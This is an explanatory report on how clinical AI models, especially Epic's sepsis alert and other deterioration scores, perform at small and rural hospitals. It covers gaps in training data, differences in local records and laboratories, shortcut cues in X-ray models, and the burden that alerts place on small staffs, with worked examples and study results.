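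But a high AUROC at such a hospital may overstate how useful the model is to staff. Much of it comes from giving low scores to people with minor problems, whom no nurse would suspect of having sepsis. Staff need help with the patients who look ill, and the triage results show that the model is less accurate for them.

Small hospitals do not always have healthier patients. One small campus of Yale New Haven had the system's oldest patients, and all three deterioration scores performed worst there. A rural hospital with an elderly population could resemble that campus more than it resembles a standalone emergency department in an Ohio suburb.

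The low rate of sepsis may also be partly an artifact of how it is measured. Sepsis-3 leaves out patients whose sepsis went untreated, so a hospital that overlooks more sepsis will record less of it.

All of the small sites in these studies also belonged to larger systems. The AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals is good evidence that a model retrained by a large system can work at a small hospital within it, but weaker evidence about an independent hospital that uses the model as Epic ships it.

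An independent hospital may not be able to predict how well a model will perform there by comparing its patients with those at the hospitals where researchers have tested the model. Singh and colleagues measured how much the patient data differed between each pair of hospitals and checked whether bigger differences went with bigger drops in accuracy. Every pair differed significantly, but the size of the difference was only weakly related to the drop. The hospitals' region, number of beds and teaching status explained some of the differences in their data but left much unexplained.

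## Which hospitals and patients are missing from the data behind the models?

Published clinical AI models rely heavily on data from large hospitals and on the same few public datasets. The available counts group patients by state, country or dataset, not by hospital size, so they don't show exactly how few small or rural hospitals took part. Much less evidence exists on whether models perform worse for patients missing from the data, and that evidence is mixed.

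### A few places supply much of the data

In the best-known US count, from 2020, Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz of Stanford University reviewed five years of studies that had trained a deep-learning model for a diagnostic task. Among the studies whose patients could be traced to a part of the country, 71% relied on the same few places, according to Medical Xpress (2020). *AI pitfalls and what not to do* identifies those places as California, Massachusetts and New York, and notes that 34 states supplied no patients. The count is old, mostly concerns medical images, and doesn't show how many patients came from rural areas within the three states.

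The most popular data source for models that use health records is a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose intensive care records make up the free database MIMIC. *BOLD*, a dataset built partly from MIMIC, lists the hospital as a teaching hospital with at least 500 beds. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* reports that one version of the database, MIMIC-III, covers 38,597 adults admitted between 2001 and 2012.

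*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Of these studies, 60% used the MIMIC database, and only 84 tested a model on patients from a new hospital. Seventy of those 84 used MIMIC or eICU, a free database from 208 US hospitals, and 36 used no other data. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospitals, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. Because so many studies tested models on the same hospitals, that average is a weak guide to how much the AUROC would fall at a small hospital.

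In sepsis research too, as many as 17 of the 34 studies that Lee and colleagues pooled used MIMIC or one other public collection. Models that predict death from sepsis also come from a narrow set of places, mainly China. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* covers 84 studies, of which 56 developed their models in China and seven in the United States, and 33 used a single center.

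Children are even scarcer in the data. A team led by Cincinnati Children's analyzed more than 200 public collections of medical images in *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026). A third of the images didn't list the patient's age. Of the 512,608 images that did, 6,026 (about 1%) were of children.

### What do device makers disclose about their test sites?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes AI software sold as a medical device and publishes a summary of the evidence for each product. These summaries should show where companies tested their models, but most don't. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Of these summaries, 82% did not give the number of test sites and 95.5% did not describe the patients' demographics. Among those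 that gave the number of sites, the median was four.

Disclosure has improved since. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the summaries for nearly all of the 1,247 devices authorized by July 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site had risen from 20% to over 50%. The language model agreed with human readers about this for 86% to 90% of the devices they checked, so the trend is probably real. But multi-site testing can still leave out small hospitals, since a test at three big teaching hospitals also counts.

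The newest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), runs to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered clinical trial. Nine of those trials reported results by subgroup, and three reported them by race or ethnicity. Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that performance in community hospitals and rural clinics is largely unknown. That seems right, although neither they nor the other two teams counted rural test sites. Counting them would be hard because so many summaries omit even the number of sites.

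These figures also say more about software that reads scans than about sepsis alerts, since radiology accounts for 78% of the devices.

### Fourteen studies of prediction models in the rural United States

About 43 million Americans live in rural counties. Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, searched three databases for studies that developed, tested or used AI in rural US health care, including clinics as well as hospitals. The search covered January 2010 to late April 2025 and returned 2,792 records, of which 26 qualified. Fourteen of these studied predictive models, and the other 12 described data systems or other infrastructure.

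None of the 14 studies was about predicting sepsis. Three were about Covid-19, and the others covered topics ranging from readmission after heart failure to premature birth. Only four reached any stage of deployment, and two of those tested a model in a clinical trial. Both trials had trouble with adoption because money and technical resources were short. One study tested a model on patients from a different place, which is the kind of test a rural hospital would most want to see.

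The count is probably a little low, because Brown and Davis relied on researchers to describe their own work as rural. For instance, it leaves out Byrd and colleagues' test of Epic's Deterioration Index in Minnesota, although three of the eight hospitals were rural. But a handful of omissions would not change the conclusion much.

Researchers could already test a model separately on small hospitals using the eICU database, which records each hospital's size and has a category for those under 100 beds. Brown and Davis say that few people use the database to study rural care. Singh and colleagues used it, but they picked its ten busiest hospitals.

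The review found no study of generative AI, the kind that writes text such as clinical notes, in a rural setting. Later research has mostly studied adoption, as in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which used survey answers from 2,174 hospitals, 792 of them rural. How often these tools make mistakes at rural hospitals is still unknown.

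### How a good average hides a failing group

When a test mixes a large group of patients with a small one, the overall result is mostly a result for the large group. Researchers use the term hidden stratification for a failure in a subgroup that a good average conceals. In this invented example, a health system tests a sepsis alert at all its hospitals together:

| | City hospitals | Rural hospitals | All |
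|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cases the alert caught | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% | 78% |

The system's reported sensitivity is 78%, but a rural hospital that relies on this figure will miss 60% of its cases. The average is almost useless as a warning because it would still have been 76% if the alert had missed all 50 rural cases.

Real proportions can be even more lopsided. At Mass General Brigham, the two critical access hospitals had 102 of the system's roughly 5,800 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition, or less than 2%. If version 2 of Epic's model had missed all 102, the system's overall sensitivity would have fallen by less than two percentage points. The model ranked patients at the two hospitals well, but we know this only because Dutta and colleagues published separate results for those hospitals.

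Researchers can easily break down a model's accuracy by hospital, because every record shows where the patient was treated. But if nobody records that a patient speaks little English or lives two hours from the hospital, researchers can't check the model's accuracy for such patients, however many there are. They also can't check accuracy by age for the third of medical images with no age attached.

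### Rare in the data is not the same as badly predicted

Showing that a model does worse on a group requires testing it on members of that group. People often infer worse performance without such a test, from a count showing only that the group was rare in the training data.

Being rare in the training data harms a group when something about it is different, such as what its symptoms mean or how staff record them, because the model has too few examples to learn the difference. But if a fever and falling blood pressure mean the same thing in a farming town as in Boston, a model can learn their meaning from patients in Boston. Critical access hospitals supplied under 6% of the visits in the study by Dutta and colleagues, and the model ranked their patients as well as those at other hospitals.

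In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) examined both claims across 171 studies of models in clinical use, most of which analyzed scans or similar tests. Their findings clearly support the first claim. About 95% of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from a low-income country.

The second claim is less certain. Average accuracy was 81.6% in the richer countries and 76.7% in the lower-middle-income ones. It was 82.0% for White and Asian patients and 79.7% for Black and multiracial patients. These differences were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence of equal accuracy, because only about eight of the patient groups came from lower-middle-income countries, too few to detect anything but a huge gap. The team also had to guess race from the patients' country when a study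 did not report it.

A clearer result in the same review is that models averaged 82.9% accuracy in the city or country where they were developed and 74.1% elsewhere. Doctors who judged the same cases scored 77.3% and 76.3%, so the cases elsewhere were probably not much harder, and the models' drop in accuracy apparently came from using them in a new place. These figures are averages over different models and diseases, so they don't show how much accuracy any one model would lose.

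There is very little evidence on rural Americans. Two of the studies that Brown and Davis reviewed compared a model's performance on rural and urban data. They did not always find a statistically significant difference, but when they did, the model performed better on the urban data.

### Does Epic's sepsis model work equally well for everyone?

Wong and colleagues checked whether version 2 performed differently across patient groups at all four of their health systems. They reported the sepsis rate, typical score and AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common among older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients. The model's accuracy closely followed each group's sepsis rate, and they found no major departures from that trend to suggest that the model worked better or worse for any group because of these characteristics.

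This is limited good news, because the trend explains a gap without removing it. If the model ranks older patients less well because more of them have sepsis, older patients still get less accurate alerts.

Two groups can also have the same AUROC while an alert misses far more cases in one of them. Suppose every score in one group is ten points too low, perhaps because those patients get fewer lab tests. The ranking within the group stays the same, and so does its AUROC. But a patient with sepsis who should have scored 40 now scores 30, and an alert set at 35 doesn't fire. The group's typical score might hint at this problem, but confirming it would require counting the missed cases.

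MetroHealth had more than 100,000 visits, but only 30 of its sepsis cases were in Asian patients and seven were in a catch-all category that included American Indian, Middle Eastern, multiracial and Pacific Islander patients. With seven cases, one more miss lowers the measured sensitivity by 14 percentage points. The audit also did not cover income, insurance, language or where patients lived, the differences most likely to matter at a poor or rural hospital.

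Nor could the audit reveal a group in which doctors overlook sepsis more often, since untreated cases don't count as sepsis in this study.

### British models in two Vietnamese hospitals

In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested how models from a rich country, Britain, perform in a poorer one, Vietnam. They trained models in Oxford to recognize Covid-19 from the vital signs and blood tests that staff record when a patient arrives, using only measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals also had. At four British hospital groups, the models' AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.82.

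They then tried the models on 3,431 patients at two infectious disease hospitals, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi. Their best model there, a neural network, was only slightly better than guessing in Ho Chi Minh City and no better in Hanoi. In Ho Chi Minh City, it flagged 91% of the patients with Covid-19 but also 86% of those without it, so a flag was almost no help in identifying who had the disease.

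The remedy was transfer learning, in which developers take a finished model and train it a little further on local patients. For comparison, the team also built models from scratch on Vietnamese data alone. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| British model, further trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| British model, further trained in Hanoi | 0.66 | 0.65 |
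| Built in Ho Chi Minh City only | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Built in Hanoi only | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Further training improved the models a lot, but they still performed worse than they had in Britain. Hanoi's result was 0.65 whether the extra training used its own patients or those of the other hospital, in Ho Chi Minh City. A small hospital with too few cases might therefore be able to use those of a similar hospital, but it would need many of them, since the Ho Chi Minh City data included 1,360 patients with Covid-19.

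National income doesn't explain the whole drop, because the patients also differed. The British data covered everyone who came in, including people with broken legs, and at most 12% of the patients had Covid-19. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, 65% to 75% of them had Covid-19, and many of the rest had other serious infections that look much like it. A British model would probably have performed poorly even at a British hospital with patients like these.

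Part of the drop may come from how staff entered the data. The lowest hemoglobin level in the Vietnamese records was 11 grams per liter, so low that Yang and colleagues suspected a mistake. Some laboratories report hemoglobin in grams per deciliter, and 11 in those units is unremarkable for a sick patient.

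## How do local records, equipment and routines change what the model sees?

The odd hemoglobin readings in Vietnam point to a more general problem. A clinical AI model receives only the data that staff and machines have entered into a patient's record. Those data depend on which tests a doctor ordered, how often a nurse took vital signs, which equipment the laboratory owns and how the hospital set up its software. The same model can therefore receive quite different data about two equally sick patients at different hospitals.

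Patient records can make a dangerous condition look safe. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a model, reported in 2015, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often, because staff sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model's scores to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that had lowered those patients' risk. The pattern might not hold at a small hospital with no intensive care unit.

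### The first-hour blood count

The best-documented example is version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which has no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Epic found that such scores varied too much and recommends ignoring them. Wong and colleagues excluded some sepsis cases for this reason, which affects how many cases the alert appears to catch.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
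|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity in the remaining cases | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated. At Michigan, for example, the alert caught 60% of the 69.9% of cases that remained, or 42% of all cases.

Counting those cases as misses is a little harsh, because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving. No alert could have given much warning, and some patients must have looked so ill that staff didn't need one. But a hospital that wants the alert to catch sepsis on arrival should know that it missed these patients.

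The exclusions may also have affected the comparison between sites. The model seems to do best on sepsis already present when patients arrive, and the exclusions removed some of those cases. They removed the largest share at Michigan, which had the lowest AUROC.

Wong and colleagues attribute differences in how quickly hospitals get blood counts to their workflows, patient volume and access to a laboratory. Differences in when sepsis began don't seem to explain the exclusion rates, because Emory had the largest share of cases beginning in the emergency department but lost the fewest to this exclusion rule.

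### What could a slow laboratory do at a small hospital?

None of the four health systems was a small independent hospital, so any conclusion about small hospitals is an inference. To get a usable score in the first hour, staff must see the patient, draw blood, run the test and release the result in that time. A small hospital might see patients and draw blood quickly because fewer people are waiting. It might be slow to run the test and release the result if one technician covers the laboratory at night, or if samples have to be sent elsewhere.

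A hospital's median turnaround time can hide how many test results arrive too late to help. *Assessment of quality of care in a pediatric emergency unit* reports that the median blood count at a large Ethiopian hospital took 45 minutes, but a quarter took 103 minutes or more. These figures don't measure delays at small American hospitals.

Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a year, 35 of them meet the criteria in the first hour, and the alert catches 60% of the cases it can score. If the blood count is back in time for 25 of those 35 patients, the other 10 have no usable score and the alert catches 54 of the 100 cases. If it is back in time for only 5, the other 30 have no usable score and the same model catches 42.

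Epic's warning covers only the first hour, which limits the problem. After that, the scores can be used even without a blood count, although they may be less accurate.

A slow laboratory would also delay the recorded start of sepsis, because several signs of organ failure come from blood tests. Some patients would then meet the criteria after the first hour and count as ordinary cases. This would lower the hospital's exclusion rate without making its patients any better off.

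### Fewer measurements, further apart

*Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* notes that staff on general wards record fewer vital signs and run fewer laboratory tests than those in emergency departments or intensive care. A hospital with few nurses may also have longer gaps between readings.

Suppose one hospital takes a patient's breathing rate every four hours and records 18, 20, 22, 26, 20 and 18. A second hospital, taking the same patient's rate every eight hours, would record only 18, 22 and 20, missing the peak of 26. The deterioration score eCART uses the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, so it would use 26 at the first hospital and 22 at the second.

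The number and timing of readings also carry information, because nurses check on patients more often when they are worried. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether this information is still useful at other hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, then tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients from 204 other US hospitals. These are the AUROCs:

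| Information given to the model | Boston, later patients | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the latest readings | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| The same, plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| The same, plus how often and when staff took readings | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patients' readings improved the predictions everywhere. Staff's measurement habits improved them in Boston but gave no clear benefit elsewhere.

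The results were slightly worse for hospitals that supplied few patients. Adding measurement habits improved predictions at 57% of the 79 hospitals with the most data. Pike reports 48% for all 204 hospitals, which implies about 42% for the other 125. This is only weak evidence of a problem at small hospitals, because results from so few patients are noisy and a hospital that supplied few patients isn't necessarily small.

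Pike also found that deleting the final 12 hours of readings hurt the models' performance more than deleting the same number of readings at random. This difference was more than four times as large for the model that used measurement habits as for the one that used only readings and trends.

Measurement habits can still be useful if a model learns them from enough different hospitals. When Pike trained models on the other hospitals' data instead, adding these habits improved predictions both in Boston and at hospitals left out of the training. Predictions improved even when the training set was no larger than the original Boston one. This fits the earlier suggestion that training at seven hospitals contributed to eCART's performance at new ones.

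### Wrong fields and different equipment

Before a model can run, someone has to match each of its inputs to a field in the hospital's records. Dutta and colleagues did this mapping for version 2 at Mass General Brigham. This isn't always possible. Pike, for example, left out patients' ventilation status and their scores on a standard coma scale because the databases recorded them too differently to compare.

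Model inputs can also be missing at large academic hospitals. *Development of Electronic Health Record–Based Prediction Models for 30-Day Readmission Risk* describes a heart attack model built at Vanderbilt and tested on patients at Dartmouth-Hitchcock. The two teams shared a data format, definitions and code, but Dartmouth-Hitchcock could not supply some of the inputs available at Vanderbilt.

Software can do some of the work of mapping local laboratory test names to standard terms. *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* reports that a tool based on a language model matched about 90% of test names correctly. Its more serious errors included picking the wrong substance and confusing blood with urine. If a model used 30 laboratory tests, a 10% error rate would give it three wrong inputs on average. Those fields would still contain numbers, so the model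 could keep producing scores without anyone noticing the errors.

Mapping can also go wrong within one hospital, when a team builds a model on stored records and then connects it to live ones. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that the distributions of the model's inputs changed with this switch, despite careful mapping.

Even a correctly mapped number can mean different things at different hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues note that manufacturers' equipment and test kits differ, and that some measurements depend on the method, the timing or the person taking them. They warn that these differences can severely harm calibration in particular. If one laboratory's analyzer reads slightly high for everyone, a model may still rank that hospital's patients correctly but overstate all their risks. *Quantitative prediction error analysis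 to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that such differences substantially affected how well models performed in use.

### Blanks and missing history

A model also needs a rule for empty fields. At Mass General Brigham, if the field for oxygen treatment was blank, the software filled in "room air", meaning the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. That is sensible where nurses reliably fill in the field when they give oxygen. But if nurses at another hospital recorded it in a free-text note instead, a patient who needs extra oxygen to keep a normal blood oxygen level would look the same in the data as one who doesn't.

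Dutta and colleagues left all other blanks empty, and the model learned from them as they were. This can work well because a blank often gives information about the patient. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) found that all the primary care patients it studied had a blood pressure reading, while more than 99% had no result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. That test isn't part of routine screening, so a blank probably means that the doctor saw no need for it, unless the hospital can't run the test, in which case the blank gives no information about the patient.

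Patients' medical history can be missing too. Duke's Sepsis Watch model uses diagnoses from the 12 months before a visit. If a patient had cancer treatment at a university hospital with separate records, the local hospital's record may not include it, and the model would score the patient as someone without cancer. *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms* suggests access to other hospitals' records or insurance data could fill some of these gaps.

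These problems don't always make a model fail. Sepsis Watch still ranked patients well in the Ohio test by Valan and colleagues, even though it relies on past diagnoses, laboratory results and medication records. But the four emergency departments in that test belong to a 1,300-bed health system, so they may have had more of their patients' history on file than an independent hospital would.

### A blood pressure model that failed at other hospitals

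Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, describe a model that estimated intensive care patients' average blood pressure from other data, such as heart rate, laboratory results and the number of times a day staff recorded vital signs. They trained it on 7,167 patients from MIMIC, but it lost all its value when they tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU, a database of US hospitals.

The study measured the model's accuracy with R², the share of the variation between patients that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than predicting the group's average for every patient scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For systolic pressure, the upper of the two blood pressure numbers, R² was 0.248 in Boston and −0.024 in eICU. The typical error rose from about 15 to 19 millimeters of mercury.

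Azam and Singh measured how much each input differed between the two databases. The largest distance was 427.8, for how often staff took measurements, compared with 13.0 for a kidney test and 9.4 for heart rate. Each distance is in the input's own units, so inputs with large values tend to have large distances, and the ranking is less informative than it looks.

Measurement frequency can't be the whole explanation. eICU lacked 6 of the model's 22 inputs, which the researchers had filled in with typical values from Boston. They therefore built a second model using only the 16 inputs found in both databases, which did not include measurement frequency. This model also failed, with R² falling from 0.214 to −0.115. However, its inputs included averages of vital signs, which still depend on when staff take readings.

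Azam and Singh then tried to fix the 16-input model. Recalibration raised its R² in eICU from −0.170 to 0.024, still almost useless. Reweighting, which gave more influence to Boston patients who resembled those in eICU, produced an R² of −0.141. They conclude that the barriers are fundamental.

That conclusion goes too far, because neither remedy used blood pressure readings from the new hospitals. The researchers fitted the recalibration to Boston patients, so the study doesn't show whether recalibrating on local patients would have worked. The model was also weak to begin with, and eICU pools many hospitals with different practices. Still, the study is evidence that a correction made without local outcomes may not help.

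### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

Shortcuts are easier to see in images. A chest X-ray can show text markers, tubes and wires as well as lungs, and all of these vary between hospitals. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a model to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was right nearly every time.

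This shows that the images contain signs of which hospital they came from, but not that a diagnostic model uses them. *DDxBasis* (2026) tested whether a diagnostic model used one such cue, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Staff usually X-ray patients from behind if they can stand, and from the front if they are too ill to leave their beds, so the view is a clue to how sick someone is. The study compared pairs of X-rays in which the view favored the right answer with pairs in which it favored the wrong one. The AUROC was 0.225 lower in the second group, so the model was relying heavily on the view.

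*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The models still ranked patients well. One had an average AUROC of 0.82 at Stanford, compared with 0.86 at the NIH. But its alert thresholds no longer worked. It had caught 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH, but it caught only one of 121 at Stanford.

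Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, are a common safeguard against such errors. Chapagai and colleagues found that using heatmaps along with the model's own confidence was barely better for spotting wrong answers than using the confidence alone.

Rafferty and Rajan also moved models from NIH to Stanford images, but their results were much worse, with the AUROC of a similar model falling from 0.92 to 0.52. This may be partly because they judged the models against labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, while Chapagai's team used the consensus of several radiologists. The labels can't explain the whole drop, since models trained at Stanford reached 0.85 on the same kind of labels. The two teams may also have prepared the images differently.

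Both teams did find that thresholds transferred poorly between hospitals. In Rafferty and Rajan's tests, the models usually flagged far too many healthy patients, the opposite of the failure with edema.

### Why clinicians' orders are strong but fragile predictors

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that a model classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal relied partly on pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already suspected an illness. Test and drug orders give a sepsis model the same kind of clue, as antibiotic orders did for version 1 of Epic's model.

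Orders are strong predictors because they reflect a clinician's judgment. A doctor may order a test because of things that are never recorded as numbers, such as the patient's color or the family's account. Hospitals collect most routine blood samples early in the morning, so a sample taken at another hour may also be a sign that someone was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which staff order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does.

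The meaning of a test order depends on local habits. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis. Doctors at the first order a lactate test only when they are worried about a patient. At the second, nurses order one for anyone with a fever or a fast pulse.

| | Ordered by worried doctors | Ordered by routine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lactate order | 100 | 400 |
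| Of these, patients with sepsis | 24 | 27 |
| Risk of sepsis given an order | 24% | 7% |

A model trained at the first hospital would learn to associate a lactate order with a 24% risk. At the second, it would greatly overstate the risk for hundreds of patients. At a third hospital that can't run the test at night, the model could treat a missing order as a sign of low risk.

Testing habits can also change with the day of the week. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* looked at patients tested for respiratory viruses. The share who had a virus was almost the same during and outside routine hours, but several blood tests were more common outside those hours, mostly on Sundays and public holidays. The study could not establish why, but a model that treats the existence of a test as a warning sign could score the same patient differently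 on a Sunday.

Orders also change once an alert starts prompting them, so a model can alter the data it depends on.

Version 2 of Epic's model evidently doesn't depend on orders alone, since its accuracy barely fell when Wong and colleagues excluded scores recorded after those orders. But all four health systems had retrained the model on their own records, so it may already have been adapted to their routines.

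## What happens after an alert fires at a hospital with few staff?

After an alert fires, a nurse or doctor has to read it, examine the patient and decide what to do, so the alert's safety depends on the staff as well as the model. The clearest improvements in care come from hospitals that assigned specific people to respond. None of them was a small independent hospital, where one or two nurses may be covering most of the building at night.

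Suppose a model flags 80% of sepsis cases, but staff act on only half of its alerts. If the alerts they skip are no different from the rest, they act on 40% of all sepsis cases. A weaker model that flags 60% of cases would do more good at a hospital where staff acted on every alert.

Real response rates can be far below half. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. They may have read others without acknowledging them. But if they acted on only 13%, even a model that flagged 80% of sepsis cases would have helped with about one case in ten.

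### How an alert can do harm

A missed case leaves the patient worse off than having no software only if staff were relying on the software to catch it. A nurse who knows that a model checks every patient every 15 minutes may look less closely at one it hasn't flagged. This false reassurance is hard to measure because nobody records the examinations that nurses decide to skip.

False alarms can lead to needless treatment. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, *C. difficile* gut infections and antibiotic resistance. Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, warns that rushing emergency doctors raises the risk of misdiagnosis and antibiotic overuse. Both happened earlier, when a proposed quality measure pushed hospitals to treat pneumonia faster.

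At a small hospital, a false alarm can also lead to an unnecessary transfer. The patient then spends an hour or more in an ambulance and ends up far from family, while the district has one fewer ambulance available.

Other patients can suffer too, because a nurse responding to an alert has less time for them. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, raised this possibility about a program at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system. To check for it, the researchers also tracked deaths and length of stay among patients who never triggered an alert.

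Finally, staff who see too many alerts stop responding to them. Workload contributes to this alert fatigue, along with the false alarms that people usually blame. In *Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance*, an article from AACN, an association of critical care nurses, staff at one health system recall that bedside nurses often dismissed sepsis alerts because they were busy with other tasks, which a more accurate model would not have reduced.

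### A year of alerts at one small hospital

The critical access hospital in the earlier example had 10,000 visits a year and a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If the model sends at most one alert per visit, the staff can expect this:

| | In a year | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 2,054 | 5.6 a day |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 72 | One every 5 days |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 1,982 | 5.4 a day |
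| Patients with sepsis whom the model misses | 18 | One every 3 weeks |

If staff take ten minutes to check each alert, they spend just under an hour a day on alerts, or 342 hours a year. That is almost five hours for each flagged patient who has sepsis.

Staff will already be treating many of the 72 patients, though. In the 2021 Michigan study, only 22% of the correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics. If the same is true here, the alert can speed up treatment for about 16 patients a year. For each of them, staff would have to check about 130 alerts, which would take about 22 hours. I think treating sepsis earlier is still worth that work, provided that staff have time to do it.

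This is most doubtful on the night shift. If patients arrived evenly around the clock, there would be about three alerts in a 12-hour night, and a correct one every ten nights. Fewer patients come at night, but fewer staff are there to see them. A nurse who worked three nights a week and answered every alert would check about 440 a year, of which 15 would be for patients with sepsis, so the nurse would be right to expect the next alert to be false.

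Nurses at a small hospital can each get more alerts even if the hospital has fewer in total. Boussina and colleagues report that San Diego's COMPOSER system produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, which means that about 140 nurses shared them. The small hospital would have only about 170 alerts a month, but if it had 12 emergency nurses, each would get about 14, more than eight times as many as a nurse in San Diego.

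The nurse who receives the alert is only the first person needed to respond to it. The doctor may be on call at home, the pharmacist may have left at five, and the same nurse may have to draw the blood, start the antibiotics and look after everyone else in the department.

### How much support do small hospitals have?

In 2022, the CDC surveyed hospitals about their sepsis programs. *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals* (Dantes, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the answers from 5,221 hospitals by number of beds. One common way to screen for sepsis was an alert based on SIRS, an older checklist of signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse.

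| | 0–25 beds | 101–250 beds | Over 500 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,580 | 1,301 | 260 |
| Committee that reviews sepsis care | 53% | 84% | 95% |
| Dedicated time for the leaders of sepsis work | 35% | 65% | 78% |
| Resources such as IT or data analyst support | 47% | 75% | 89% |
| Alert based on a predictive model | 21% | 39% | 54% |
| Alert based on SIRS | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| No standard process for spotting sepsis | 15% | 6% | 1% |

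About 330 of the smallest hospitals already had a predictive alert in 2022. The published figures don't show whether these hospitals also had data support and dedicated time for their sepsis leaders. Only 35% of hospitals this size gave those leaders any dedicated time, so some of the 330 may well have been running a model that nobody had time to manage.

Among small hospitals that had a sepsis committee, 73% included the pharmacy on it, compared with 68% of the largest hospitals. The small hospitals' committees were much less likely to include critical care (31% compared with 83%) or IT (28% compared with 55%).

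The hospitals reported all of this themselves, and the CDC did not check it. The survey also had no question about who responds to alerts overnight, which matters more to patients than whether the hospital has a committee.

### A weak model with a strong response

MetroHealth, the safety-net system in Cleveland, tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in a randomized trial in 2019. The same model did badly in Michigan and Houston, but it seems to have helped patients at MetroHealth, most likely because of the workflow the hospital built around it.

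Tarabichi describes about two years of preparation. A committee of emergency doctors, infection specialists, pharmacists and informatics staff first ran the model for nine months without showing its alerts to clinicians. The model flagged fewer than 12 emergency patients a day. Of the flagged patients with a suspected infection, 27% died or spent three days in intensive care. The alert came before antibiotics 54% of the time, so it could have led to earlier treatment for some patients.

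The committee then decided that the alert's purpose was to get antibiotics to patients faster, and gave pharmacists a central role in the response. It trained staff and standardized sepsis treatment for everyone before the trial began. It also chose to show a plain flag instead of a score, because staff could act on a flag without interpreting a number.

From August to December 2019, the last digit of each patient's internal ID number determined whether staff would see the alert. For one group, a flag appeared on the board that lists the department's patients, and a pharmacist got a notification. For the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, published the trial, and these are the results from Tarabichi's presentation:

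| | Alert visible (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median time from alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median time from order to first dose | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Deaths in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) |

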